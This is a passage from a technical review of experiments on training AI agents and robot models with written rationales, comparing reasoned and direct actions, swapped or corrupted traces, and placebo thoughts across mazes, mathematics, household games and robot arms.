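In several of these experiments, rationales help little on familiar tasks and more on new ones. The maze experiment shows this most strongly. The results of Song and colleagues and of Hu and Clune suggest the same pattern, although in BabyAI the thoughts also helped on ordinary missions. Lee and colleagues found large effects but tested only unfamiliar apps, so their results fit the pattern but cannot confirm it.

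In the results of Liu and colleagues, rationales helped more on familiar problems than on new ones, adding 8.5 percentage points compared with 5.5. The gain is also larger on familiar problems when medians replace averages. With only three familiar problems, this is weak evidence that rationales help more on familiar tasks, but the large gain on CIFAR-10, one of the three, is hard to reconcile with the idea that rationales matter only for new tasks.

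Part of the pattern is a ceiling effect, because an agent that already solves almost every training maze has little room to improve there. That cannot explain the results of Song and colleagues, whose agents scored only 41 to 46 on familiar tasks and still gained almost nothing from rationales.

Learning theory better explains their case. A policy that fits the expert's actions by accident, such as one that always clicks on the blue shirt, does well as long as the test resembles the training data. Rationales that help rule out such policies therefore matter mainly on new tasks.

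Machine-learning problems may be different because even a familiar one has no fixed solution to memorise. The agent has to interpret each result before deciding what to change next, and it learned from the actions of GPT-4o-mini, whose solutions were often far from the best possible. If this is right, the useful distinction is whether an agent can succeed by repeating what it has seen, and novelty matters only because it usually makes this harder.

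The studies also differ widely in what they call "new". Yang and colleagues changed the layout of the maze but kept the rules, Hu and Clune made the missions longer and more complex, Song and colleagues changed the type of task, and Lee and colleagues changed all the apps. Song and colleagues made what looks like the biggest change but found some of the smallest gains, so the benefit does not simply grow with the novelty of the task.

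### What else the rationales change

Removing rationales shortens the training text, so an action-only model learns from fewer tokens in the same number of passes through the data. Hu and Clune addressed this by doubling the number of action-only episodes, which hardly improved the action-only model. The language-model comparisons have no equivalent control, such as replacing each rationale with unrelated text of the same length.

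Rationales from a stronger model can also pass on knowledge that the actions do not show. For example, a rationale might include the fact that an app returns only the first page of a list. Such facts would improve the trained agent without teaching it to reason.

Lee and colleagues also produced a dataset with a weaker teacher, GLM-4.7 instead of GLM-5.1, and kept its reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B trained on this dataset completed 68.2% of the normal AppWorld tasks and 54.2% of the challenge tasks. It did much better than when it was trained on the stronger teacher's actions without reasoning, which gave 56.1% and 44.9%, and the same was true on OfficeBench. For this model, including the reasoning mattered more than using the stronger teacher. The weaker teacher may still have known much that the student did not, so this result does not rule out a transfer of knowledge.

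None of the comparisons shows directly whether rationales make an agent more consistent. Song and colleagues set their models to give the most likely output each time, which leaves little variation to measure. Lee and colleagues ran every task eight times but reported only the average for the agent trained without reasoning. That average leaves pass^8, the chance of eight successes in a row, almost completely open. For an agent with average success p, it can lie anywhere between p⁸ and p. On the normal AppWorld tasks this gives:

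| Training data | Average success | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning removed | 56.1% | 1.0% | 56.1% |
| Reasoning kept | 74.5% | 9.5% | 74.5% |

The ranges overlap enough that either agent could be more consistent. AppWorld also has a stricter score that counts a scenario as solved only if the agent completes every variant of its task. The agent trained with reasoning completed 74.5% of the normal tasks but only 54.5% of the scenarios. Lee and colleagues do not report the scenario score for the agent trained without reasoning, which would show whether rationales help an agent cope with small changes to a task.

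The language-model comparisons also change two things at once, because an agent trained on rationales normally writes them during the test too. The benefit could come from what the agent learned during training, or from the extra computation and notes that writing provides at each step. To tell these apart, researchers have to train an agent on rationales and then make it act without writing any.

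## Agents trained with rationales that act without writing them

A robot arm may need several new commands every second, and writing a rationale before each one can take too long. Robotics researchers have therefore looked for models that learn from rationales but can act without writing them. If an agent acts as well without writing a rationale as it does after writing one, the benefit of the rationales must have come from training.

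### Embodied chain of thought

In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a vision-language-action model to write a rationale before moving a robot arm. This kind of model receives a camera image and an instruction and produces the arm's next movement as a few tokens. The table shows what the rationale for one step contains when the instruction is to put a carrot in a red bowl.

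| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | The instruction in other words |
| Plan | Move to the carrot, grasp it, move to the bowl, release it |
| Subtask | The robot already holds the carrot, so it should move to the bowl |
| Movement | The bowl is to the robot's right, so it should move right |
| Gripper | The gripper's position in the image |
| Objects | The name and position of each object in the image |

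Zawalski and colleagues generated these texts automatically for 2.5 million recorded steps. Vision models located the objects and the gripper, and a program computed the movement from where the arm went over the next four time steps. The "movement" line is therefore a coarse version of the action that the model being trained has to predict. Google's Gemini model wrote the plan and the explanations, adding a reason for each movement after it had been recorded.

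Compared with training the same model on actions alone, adding the rationales raised success from 44% to 66% with the usual camera angle and from 30% to 64% with an unfamiliar one. A version that wrote only about subtasks reached 48% from both angles. Much of the gain therefore came from the lines about positions and movements.

The rationale also influenced what the robot arm did. On the hardest tasks, a person could interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall", and ChatGPT rewrote the rationale to match. This raised the success rate from 32% to 80%. Zawalski and colleagues still warn that the model could write one plan and carry out another. Writing the rationale was also slow, because each step took about 350 tokens instead of 7.

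### Three explanations for the gain

Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, set out three possible explanations for the gain from embodied chain of thought and built training methods to isolate each one:

- **Better representations.** Learning to write about objects and subtasks may give the network internal features that are also useful for choosing actions. In *pre-training*, the model learns to write rationales first and to act afterwards. In *co-training*, it learns both at once from separate examples. In *reasoning dropout*, it learns to write and then act, but random parts of the rationale are missing from each example, and sometimes all of it.
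- **A learning curriculum.** A rationale in the input makes the action easier to predict, so the model can start with an easy task and work up to acting from the image alone. *Scaffolding* is the same as reasoning dropout, except that the model only reads the rationales and never learns to write them.
- **Extra computation.** More tokens give the network more processing before it acts, whatever the tokens say. To test this, the researchers replaced the rationales with a run of identical full stops.

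They trained a model with one billion parameters on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. The test included the standard tasks and two harder versions, one with objects in unusual starting positions and one that also had distracting objects. Each agent made 13,500 attempts, and the standard error of each average is about 0.4 points.

| Training | Text before acting | Standard tasks | Average of all three versions | Change from actions only |
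|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | None | 82.0% | 67.4% | |
| Full reasoning | Rationale | 90.8% | 76.6% | +9.2 |
| Reasoning dropout | None | 89.4% | 76.4% | +9.0 |
| Pre-training | None | 87.1% | 72.8% | +5.4 |
| Scaffolding | None | 84.1% | 70.3% | +2.9 |
| Co-training | None | 84.2% | 69.3% | +1.9 |
| Contentless tokens | 100 to 300 full stops | 78.9–79.8% | 63.4–63.9% | −3.8 |

On these tasks, once the model had learned from rationales, writing them when it acted added almost nothing. Scaffolding and reasoning dropout differ only in whether the model learns to write the rationale, and this difference accounts for about six of the nine points that dropout gained. Learning to write rationales therefore helped more than reading them.

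Co-training also teaches the model to write rationales, but it helped little. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model learned the two skills with largely separate parts of the network, so the features it learned for writing did not affect its actions. They did not look inside the network to check. Pre-training also had the advantage of 100,000 training steps on rationales on top of the usual 200,000.

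The contentless tokens are weaker evidence than they appear that LIBERO-90 needs no long serial calculation. A full stop is the same whatever the network has worked out so far, unlike a written intermediate result, so in theory such tokens add parallel computation but no serial steps. The dropout agent provides stronger evidence, because it did so well without writing anything.

Writing out the reasoning still seemed to help on a real robot arm. Chen and colleagues used a larger model, with seven billion parameters, and tested each agent 111 times. The full-reasoning agent succeeded in 77.5% of attempts, the pre-training agent in 69.4%, the dropout agent in 60.4% and the action-only agent in 50.5%, with standard errors of four to five percentage points. Without written reasoning, the dropout agent more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. It succeeded in placing objects on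 a raised target 25% of the time, compared with 58% when it wrote its reasoning first.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the data. LIBERO-90 has only 90 tasks, so its rationales vary little and a model can absorb them, while the real-robot data covers thousands of tasks. But the "dropout" agent in the real-robot test was Zawalski and colleagues' model with rationale writing switched off. It could act directly only because many steps in its training data happened to lack a rationale, so part of the 17-point drop may come from poor preparation for direct action. The pre-trained agent, which the researchers did prepare to act directly, was only eight points behind full reasoning, a gap that chance could explain with 111 attempts each.

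Direct action was much faster than full reasoning, with 3 to 4 decisions per second compared with 0.3 to 0.5 on the same graphics card. Faster hardware and optimised software raised full reasoning to about one decision per second.

### Hiding the rationale from the action

Researchers can also deliberately train a model to act both with and without writing a rationale first. In *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025) used a marker in the input to set whether the model acts directly, writes first or follows text it is given. On three of their hardest simulated tasks, the model did about equally well whether or not it wrote first. On a real robot arm, it succeeded 63% of the time when acting directly, compared with 41% for a model trained without rationales. Mazzaglia and colleagues expect writing to still help on tasks that require memory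 or more advanced reasoning.

These methods change the training data as well as the behaviour at test time, because the model has to be trained to act without a rationale. In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) avoided changing the data by training two versions of their model on identical sequences. The model has a language part, which reads the images and writes the rationale, and an action part, which reads the language part's internal activations and produces the movement. In one version, they blocked the action part from reading the activations at the rationale's tokens.

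In the notation of the first section, the ordinary version chooses its action with π(a | z, o) and the blocked version with π(a | o). Both versions still learn to write the rationale z. The blocked version's action depends only on the observation o, unlike in the strict chain described by Foutter and colleagues, where the action depends only on the rationale.

| Test | No rationales | Action part reads the rationale | Action part cannot read it |
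|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME, counting tasks | 79.0 | 86.7 | 89.5 |
| RMBench, memory tasks | 60.4 | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| LIBERO-Plus, altered scenes | 67.6 | 73.5 | 72.9 |
| Simulated driving | 46.4 | 52.3 | 52.5 |

The blocked version did as well as the ordinary one on every test. It did not need to write a rationale on LIBERO-Plus, where it chose its action in 147 milliseconds instead of 495, or in driving, where it took 127 instead of 269. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) gives related evidence that this kind of training improves a model's representations. Its method trains a robot model to match its activations to descriptions of each phase of a task, then discards the descriptions. After training, the phases were about twice as distinct in the model's activations.

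In the first two tests in the table, the robot adds each subtask it writes to a list that it reads at later steps. The model trained without rationales has no such list, so these tests also measure the effect of this form of retention. In one RMBench task, the robot has to press a button a given number of times, and the list is its only record of how many times it has done so. Success on that task was 7.7% without rationales, 73.3% in the ordinary version and 74.3% in the blocked one. The other three RMBench tasks showed almost no difference. The robot needed the text to count, but it could write it while moving, in time for the next decision.

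Results from robots may not carry over to other agents, or even to every robot model. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) found that chain of thought can do harm or add nothing if a model's design does not align it with the way the model produces actions. In the file-locking task of *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), writing new reasoning at each step helped far more than keeping earlier reasoning, and the agent's actions followed the reasoning it wrote.

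Lu and colleagues suggest that their driving model could still write rationales while it drives, so that people can interpret its behaviour. Such a rationale could not have influenced the car's movement, even if it matched what the car did.

### Direct and reasoned actions in language agents

*Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of action in language agents as training progressed. The agents were tested in the household game ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (a text simulation of school science experiments) and BFCL (a test of how well models call software tools). Most of the agents were Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, trained on successful GPT-5.4 trajectories that included rationales.

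At each saved stage of training, the researchers obtained two actions from the model for the same situation. For the reasoned action, the model wrote a chain of thought first. For the direct action, they started its reply with the marker that opens an action, so it acted without writing a rationale. The model's input listed recent observations and actions but no earlier rationales, so the direct action could not draw on any written reasoning.

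As training went on, reasoned and direct actions both matched the expert's more often, improving in parallel. They also agreed with each other more often. On unseen ALFWorld tasks, agents succeeded more often with reasoned actions than with direct ones, by a margin that stayed about the same throughout training. Liu and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to judge which of the two actions was better in the same situation. It picked the reasoned action more often, at a rate that was stable across training. People agreed with 93 of the 100 judgments they checked.

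An unchanged gap between the success rates of direct and reasoned actions does not necessarily mean that training did nothing for the agents' reasoning. Suppose training raises the success rate of direct actions from 40% to 70% and that of reasoned actions from 50% to 80%. The gap stays at ten points, but writing a rationale first now prevents a third of the failures that direct action would produce, up from a sixth. Liu and colleagues say that their results do not settle whether the underlying ability to reason improved. The experiment also does not show how much of the improvement in direct actions came from the rationales, because all the agents trained on them. Some of the improvement may have come from the expert's actions alone.

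### When the rationale and the situation disagree

Liu and colleagues then replaced the agent's own rationale with one from another situation that supported a different action, so that it conflicted with the rest of the input. They cut the substitute off at various points and made the agent act immediately. Agents from later in training were more likely to stick to the action they would have given without a rationale. The same trend appeared in all three environments, after reinforcement learning, and in a Llama model.

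Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the agents rely more on the input and less on the rationale. A more favourable reading is that the agents ignore advice they can't follow, as a better agent should. A borrowed rationale may recommend picking up a tomato in a kitchen that has none, and the ALFWorld input lists every action that is currently possible. To separate the two readings, a test would have to insert a rationale that recommends a possible and plausible action different from the agent's choice.

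The researchers also looked for a cause inside the network. When the agent produces an action, nearly 80% of its attention falls on the input and the rest on the rationale. Attention combines information from earlier tokens. Each token i has a vector vᵢ and receives a weight αᵢ, and the result is

o = Σ αᵢ vᵢ.

If L is the training loss on the action, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂vᵢ = αᵢ · δ, where δ = ∂L/∂o.

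The factor δ is the same for every token, so a token's share of this training signal equals its share of the attention. The network computes each vᵢ from the token's activation hᵢ by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. The gradient for W therefore splits into two sums:

∂L/∂W = Σ(input) αᵢ δ hᵢᵀ + Σ(rationale) αᵢ δ hᵢᵀ.

If most of the attention falls on the input, the first sum will tend to be larger, and training on the action will mainly strengthen the route from the input to the action. This fits a direct measurement of the gradients on the network's activations, in which 73% to 85% of their total size fell on the input, depending on the model and environment.

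The argument has gaps. The formula leaves out the part of the gradient that changes the attention weights. The attention shares are also totals across tokens, and the input is much longer than the rationale. If the input has 900 tokens and the rationale 100, an 80% share for the input means that each rationale token receives more than twice as much attention as each input token. A rationale can also determine which parts of the input the model attends to. After writing "take the lettuce", an agent may attend to "lettuce 1" in the list of possible actions to copy it, and the measurement would count that as attention to the input.

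Liu and colleagues found some evidence that input length matters. On mathematics, medical and science questions, which have short inputs, agreement between direct answers and answers after reasoning did not rise during training. But these questions also differ from agent tasks in other ways. For example, many of them require a calculation.

### Training less on the action

If training on the action strengthens the direct route, training on it less should make agents rely more on their reasoning. In a random 30% of the training examples, Liu and colleagues ignored the loss on the action and trained only on the rationale. The table shows average scores out of 100 for Qwen3-8B. DPO trains a model to prefer one response to another, and FRODO is an earlier method for making answers depend more on the reasoning.

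| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 55 | 25 | 58 |
| Imitation, 30% of actions ignored | 63 | 27 | 62 |
| DPO | 59 | 29 | 62 |
| FRODO | 61 | 30 | 64 |
| DPO, 30% of actions ignored | 65 | 35 | 67 |

The same change was applied to GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. Out-of-domain tasks are types not included in training, such as household tasks that involve cooling an object.

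| Model and training | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, out-of-domain | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, out-of-domain | BFCL, familiar | BFCL, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 82 | 44 | 46 | 22 | 69 | 61 |
| Qwen3-4B, 30% ignored | 83 | 52 | 49 | 24 | 71 | 64 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 95 | 86 | 57 | 40 | 74 | 63 |
| Qwen3-8B, 30% ignored | 95 | 89 | 61 | 44 | 77 | 69 |

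Ignoring some of the actions improved eleven of the twelve scores and left the other unchanged. The average gain was about four points on out-of-domain tasks and two on familiar ones. Each figure is an average of three runs, but the smaller gains are hard to judge without a measure of the variation between runs.

It is less clear that the method works by weakening the direct route to actions, as Liu and colleagues propose. In favour of this explanation, the lead of reasoned over direct actions generally grew in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and agents no longer became more resistant to conflicting rationales during training. In BFCL, however, the lead grew in some cases and shrank in others. The share of ignored actions also mattered little. With imitation on ALFWorld, ignoring 10% of the actions gave a score of 61, 30% gave 63, 50% gave 61 and 70% gave 60. If the explanation were right, one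 might expect a larger share to bring a larger benefit, at least up to a point. The method may simply keep the model from memorising the expert's actions, which would also help on new tasks.

The robot studies treat it as a success when a model acts well without writing a rationale, while Liu and colleagues see this as a shortcut that can harm generalisation. The two views are compatible if the features a model learns from rationales carry over to new tasks in some domains but not others. Models that acted directly did well on LIBERO-Plus, which tests altered scenes. Liu and colleagues' out-of-domain tasks often require a new sequence of steps, where habits learned on familiar tasks may work poorly.

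### Removing rationales one step at a time

In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to write rationales only where doing so makes a difference. They took successful trajectories, kept the rationales up to some step, and deleted all later ones. The agent could often still produce the recorded actions without them. Some rationales supported only the next action, and others supported several.

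Generating new actions for every possible deletion would be expensive, so Cheng and colleagues used a cheaper test. Let ℓ be the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of a recorded action. For every action from the current step onwards, they calculated

d = ℓ(with the rationale) − ℓ(without it).

They deleted the rationale only if d was at most 0.001 for all of these actions. At that limit, the probability of each token falls by about 0.1% on average. They worked forward from the second step and tested each deletion with the earlier ones already made, so small losses can add up over a long trajectory.

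The agent first learned by imitating the shortened trajectories. During reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test on the agent's own successful attempts. They stopped rewarding the rationales that made no difference and trained the agent to end its reasoning immediately at those steps. The table compares the result with ordinary imitation and reinforcement learning for Qwen3.5-9B. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and DeepSearch is a set of questions that require searching for information.

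| Test | Success, ordinary | Success, adaptive | Reasoning tokens, ordinary | Reasoning tokens, adaptive | Steps without a rationale, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 74.6% | 73.3% | 2,073 | 1,403 | 70% |
| WebShop | 52.0% | 53.4% | 2,702 | 535 | 56% |
| AppWorld | 65.3% | 65.1% | 3,545 | 1,900 | 52% |
| DeepSearch | 35.8% | 35.0% | 2,163 | 822 | 6% |

Success changed by less than 1.5 points, while reasoning tokens fell by 32% to 80%. In DeepSearch, the agent still wrote at nearly every step, but more briefly. As in the earlier comparisons, these averages don't show whether reliability changed.

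A simpler method, AdaptThink, adds a small reward for each skipped rationale in a successful attempt. It did better on AppWorld, with 68.7% success, but worse on the other three tests. Cutting too much reasoning can also hurt performance. Cheng and colleagues tried a version that went back to rewarding all rationales in successful attempts but still trained the agent to end its reasoning early. That agent used only 124 reasoning tokens per WebShop task, and its success fell to 46.0%.

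The remaining rationales tend to appear where something has changed. In one ScienceWorld task, the agent had to make violet paint. It planned to pick up the red paint, learned that it could not pick up a liquid, and wrote a new rationale about pouring the paint into a cup. It then poured in the blue paint, mixed the two and finished the task without writing another rationale.

Those last actions were direct, but the agent could still read its earlier plan, so it did not have to rely on the original observation alone. Liu and colleagues' agent had no earlier plan to read when it acted directly. Cheng and colleagues' procedure also never deletes the first rationale, which often contains the plan for the whole task. An action with no rationale of its own may therefore depend on one that the agent wrote many steps earlier.

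## Training on wrong, swapped or empty rationales

If rationales help an agent because of their content, training on false ones should hurt its performance. Deleting the rationales cannot test this, so several studies make them wrong instead. Most of these studies use mazes or mathematics, so their results may not apply to agents.

### Search traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers (about 380 million parameters) from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of a search for the goal, and the resulting path, called the plan.

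The traces came from A*, a standard search program. A* keeps an open list of squares to explore and a closed list of squares it has finished. It scores each square by adding g, the number of steps from the start, and h, the number of steps to the goal if there were no walls. It repeatedly moves the open square with the lowest score to the closed list and adds that square's free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it moves the goal square to the closed list. The trace records each operation with the square's coordinates, g and h.

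Each line of a trace has an exact meaning, so a program can check the trace by carrying out its operations one by one. The checker rejects a trace if, for example, a line is malformed, enters a wall, or closes a square that is not on the open list. It also rejects a trace that never reaches the goal or whose path differs from the plan.

The researchers then shuffled the traces among the 500,000 training mazes, so each maze kept its correct plan but the trace before it described a search of an unrelated maze. For each maze type, the table shows the percentage of 1,000 test mazes for which the network gave a path to the goal. The Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first types have no loops, the "cave" type has open areas, and the "random" type has walls in random squares.

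| Training mazes | Training text | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Cave | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Plan only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct trace | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped trace | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random | Correct trace | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random | Swapped trace | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

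Swapped traces worked about as well as correct ones for networks trained on Wilson mazes, and better for those trained on random mazes. When the researchers repeated the random-maze training from different initial weights, swapped traces again did better on all five test sets. None of the traces these networks wrote was valid.

A swapped trace contains no information about the right plan, so the network must learn to work out the plan from the maze itself. The network trained on swapped traces still did far better than the one trained on plans alone. The trace may help by giving the network thousands of extra tokens to process before it answers. Learning to write searches may also teach it useful features, such as which squares are neighbours. Replacing the trace with full stops would give the network the extra processing without the practice at writing searches, although in robots such tokens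 slightly reduced success.

A simpler possible reason why swapped traces beat correct ones is that a network that relies on its trace will fail when the trace goes wrong, and a trace of thousands of tokens has many chances to do so. Of the two networks trained on random mazes, the one trained on correct traces wrote malformed traces in 31% of its attempts, compared with 4% for the one trained on swapped traces. This 27-point difference is larger than the 17-point difference in their average accuracy.

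In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy was 60% to 65% when they swapped a quarter, half or three-quarters of them, lower than when they swapped none or all. They conclude that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. Training data for real agents often mix good and bad rationales, so the partly swapped case may be the most relevant to them.

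### Correct plans after invalid traces

The networks trained on correct traces sometimes gave a correct plan after an invalid trace. This was rare on familiar Wilson mazes, where 98% of correct plans followed a valid trace. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on Wilson mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens and tested it on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500. Accuracy fell to 16%, and only about half of the correct plans followed a valid trace.

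Valmeekam and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the trace's meaning does not drive the plan. But their check marks a whole trace invalid for one wrong operation, even on a branch that the final path never uses. A person can likewise make a harmless slip in a long calculation and still rely on the rest. Stronger evidence comes from traces that followed all the search rules but led to a different path from the plan. These made up 8% of attempts by the Wilson network, averaged over the five test sets.

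Reinforcement learning on 10,000 new mazes made the plans more accurate without making the traces consistently more valid. For the network trained on correct traces of random mazes, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct plans that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. These figures imply that the improvement came from correct plans with invalid traces, which rose from 11% to 50% of all attempts, while correct plans with valid traces fell from 46% to 39%.

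After reinforcement learning, the Wilson network improved from 79.9% to 89.6% on its own type of maze, and its traces stayed about as valid as before. The corresponding network trained on swapped traces improved from 83.3% to 99.5% but still wrote no valid traces. This kind of reinforcement learning rewards only the plan, so it does not directly favour valid traces.

Trace length was also a poor measure of maze difficulty. The Wilson network solved only five of 100 grids with the start and goal in open space. It often wrote until it reached its length limit, although A* would have needed very few steps.

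### The same swap in a pretrained model

A network trained only on mazes may use a trace differently from a pretrained language model. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned one such language model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the search written out in English sentences.

| Training text | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Cave | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
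| Correct trace | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped trace | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The paper treats these results as largely consistent with those of the small networks, because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than the original Qwen3-8B, which solved 1.3% of Wilson mazes. But training on plans alone achieved the same improvement. The content of the trace did matter in this model. Swapped traces brought no real gain over plans alone and clearly lowered accuracy on cave mazes, while correct traces raised accuracy on depth-first mazes by 21 points, and every correct plan for a loop-free maze came after a valid trace.

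However, correct traces lowered accuracy on cave mazes by eight points. The paper notes that Qwen3-8B may have seen maze problems before, which would help explain why it needed no trace on Wilson mazes.

A related experiment on question answering, summarised in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. Three members of their group split questions into smaller problems with checkable answers, then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on either correct or incorrect steps, always followed by the correct final answer. The models trained on incorrect steps did better. Those trained on correct steps often reached the right answer after writing wrong steps. The results may differ because a pretrained model can answer many such questions without intermediate steps, whereas a long path through a maze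 is harder to find without them.

### Wrong digits and misplaced steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged rationales in more varied ways in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long mathematics solutions written by another model and measured its average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
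| No further training | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Reasoning steps in random order | 56.1 |
| Reasoning steps deleted | 49.5 |
| Reasoning steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

The paper understates the harm from wrong content when it concludes that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of single steps has little effect. Training on correct solutions raised accuracy by 9.6 points. The gain was 3.2 points smaller with wrong answers and 4.3 points smaller with random digits, so these errors removed between a third and almost half of the benefit. The exact shares are uncertain because some of the tests are small. One has only 30 problems, so a single answer shifts the average by 0.8 points.

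Performance collapses suddenly when all digits are random because all ten digits are then equally likely in each position, so the model can't learn which is right. When only 70% of digits are replaced by random ones, the original digit still appears in each position with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, while each of the other nine appears with probability 0.07. A model that learns to write the most likely digit can therefore still learn the right one. The experiment shows that models can tolerate random errors, but they would probably learn a mistake that their teacher makes every time.

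"Structure" here also includes much of what the steps mean. A counting step in the middle of a geometry proof is the wrong content for that problem, even if the step is correct in itself. After training on such steps, the model scored 12 points lower than it did without the training. It referred to earlier steps that did not exist and wrote "Case 2" without a "Case 1". By contrast, the steps in a swapped maze trace all belong to a single search, which may be one reason training on them did less harm to the small networks.

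### Correct rationales that teach different habits

Rationales can also differ in value when they all lead to the right answer. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compares solutions to the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, keeping only those with correct answers. Four smaller models were trained on each set of solutions. All four did better on average with the gpt-oss solutions, by about 5 points for the three Qwen models and 21 for Llama-3.1-8B. Yet the DeepSeek solutions were easier to reproduce, with a training loss of 0.2 to 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for the gpt-oss solutions.

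An AI model labelled the steps in the solutions. It classed about 33% of DeepSeek's steps as proposing a new idea, compared with 23% of gpt-oss's. DeepSeek's proposals also more often came one after another, with no deduction between them. A student model trained on the DeepSeek solutions showed the same pattern and sometimes returned to ideas it had already abandoned.

The two teachers differ in many ways, so this comparison alone does not show that the habit caused the lower scores. A filtering experiment on the DeepSeek data gives better evidence. The researchers removed the 10% of solutions with the largest share of steps containing words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". With a long output limit, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 54.9% to 58.5%. Removing the 10% with the smallest share instead lowered the score slightly, to 54.5%. Removing the longest 20% of solutions instead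 lowered it to 48.4%, so the improvement did not come from shorter text.

The kind of reasoning in a rationale therefore affects what a model learns, even when the answer is correct. But these experiments do not compare true rationales with false ones, because an abandoned idea may contain no false statement.

### Empty thoughts in an agent's examples

Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, changed the thoughts in the prompts given to agents in ALFWorld, the household game, without training the agents. The standard ReAct prompt contains two example trajectories with thoughts, both for the same kind of task as the test. The placebo version replaces those thoughts with general encouragement, such as to take a deep breath and work step by step. The last column shows results with ordinary thoughts but both examples from a different kind of task.

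| Model | No thoughts | ReAct thoughts | Placebo thoughts | Examples of another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 30.0 | 6.6 |

Changing the example task lowered success far more than emptying the thoughts did. When GPT-3.5-Instruct was given examples of placing one object but had to place two, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. For GPT-4, leaving the thoughts out worked best by far.

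Claude Opus is the exception, because replacing useful thoughts with placebo thoughts almost halved its success rate, leaving it 13 points lower than with no thoughts at all. Claude played only 60 games with each prompt, so the 13-point gap could be due to chance, but the 27-point gap between useful and placebo thoughts is probably real. The models tended to copy the format of their examples, so a placebo prompt may have led Claude to write encouragement where it would otherwise have written a plan.

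These models are now old. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the same work, dates its experiments to April and May 2024. The models also often failed to act on their own thoughts. GPT-3.5-Instruct chose an invalid action 40% of the time after writing a thought.

The content of a worked example can also mislead a model. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes models copying steps from an example in the prompt because the example shares words with the question. In one case, the example split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums of around 18. The model did the same in a problem about divisibility by 22, which requires a different test, so it must have used the example's content.

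### The case against reading the text as thought

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating the text a model writes before its answer as a record of its thinking. Models learn from human writing, so their text will resemble human reasoning whether or not it plays the same role. For example, a model may write "aha" without the sudden change in understanding that the word usually marks in a person. The only certain effect is that the word is added to the context for the model's next step.

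They think the text works like an addition to the prompt, which the model has learned to write because it makes a correct answer more likely, so it does not have to make sense to people. They report that long DeepSeek-R1 traces were the most useful for training other models, but people found them the hardest to understand. In another experiment, they found that people were more likely to accept wrong answers when shown a model's reasoning or a summary of it. They therefore recommend checking the solution itself.

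The claim is only that the text does not need to have a meaning that people understand, though it can. The swapped traces support this well for small networks. They do not show that a model trained on correct rationales ignores the rationales, because two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways. The "aha" argument has a similar gap, because a change in the network's computation could come first and cause it to write "aha".

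### From mazes to agents

A network trained to solve mazes writes its whole plan at once and gets no feedback on whether a move worked. An agent can recover from a bad rationale if the next observation contradicts it, but a false statement that stays in its context can still mislead it later.

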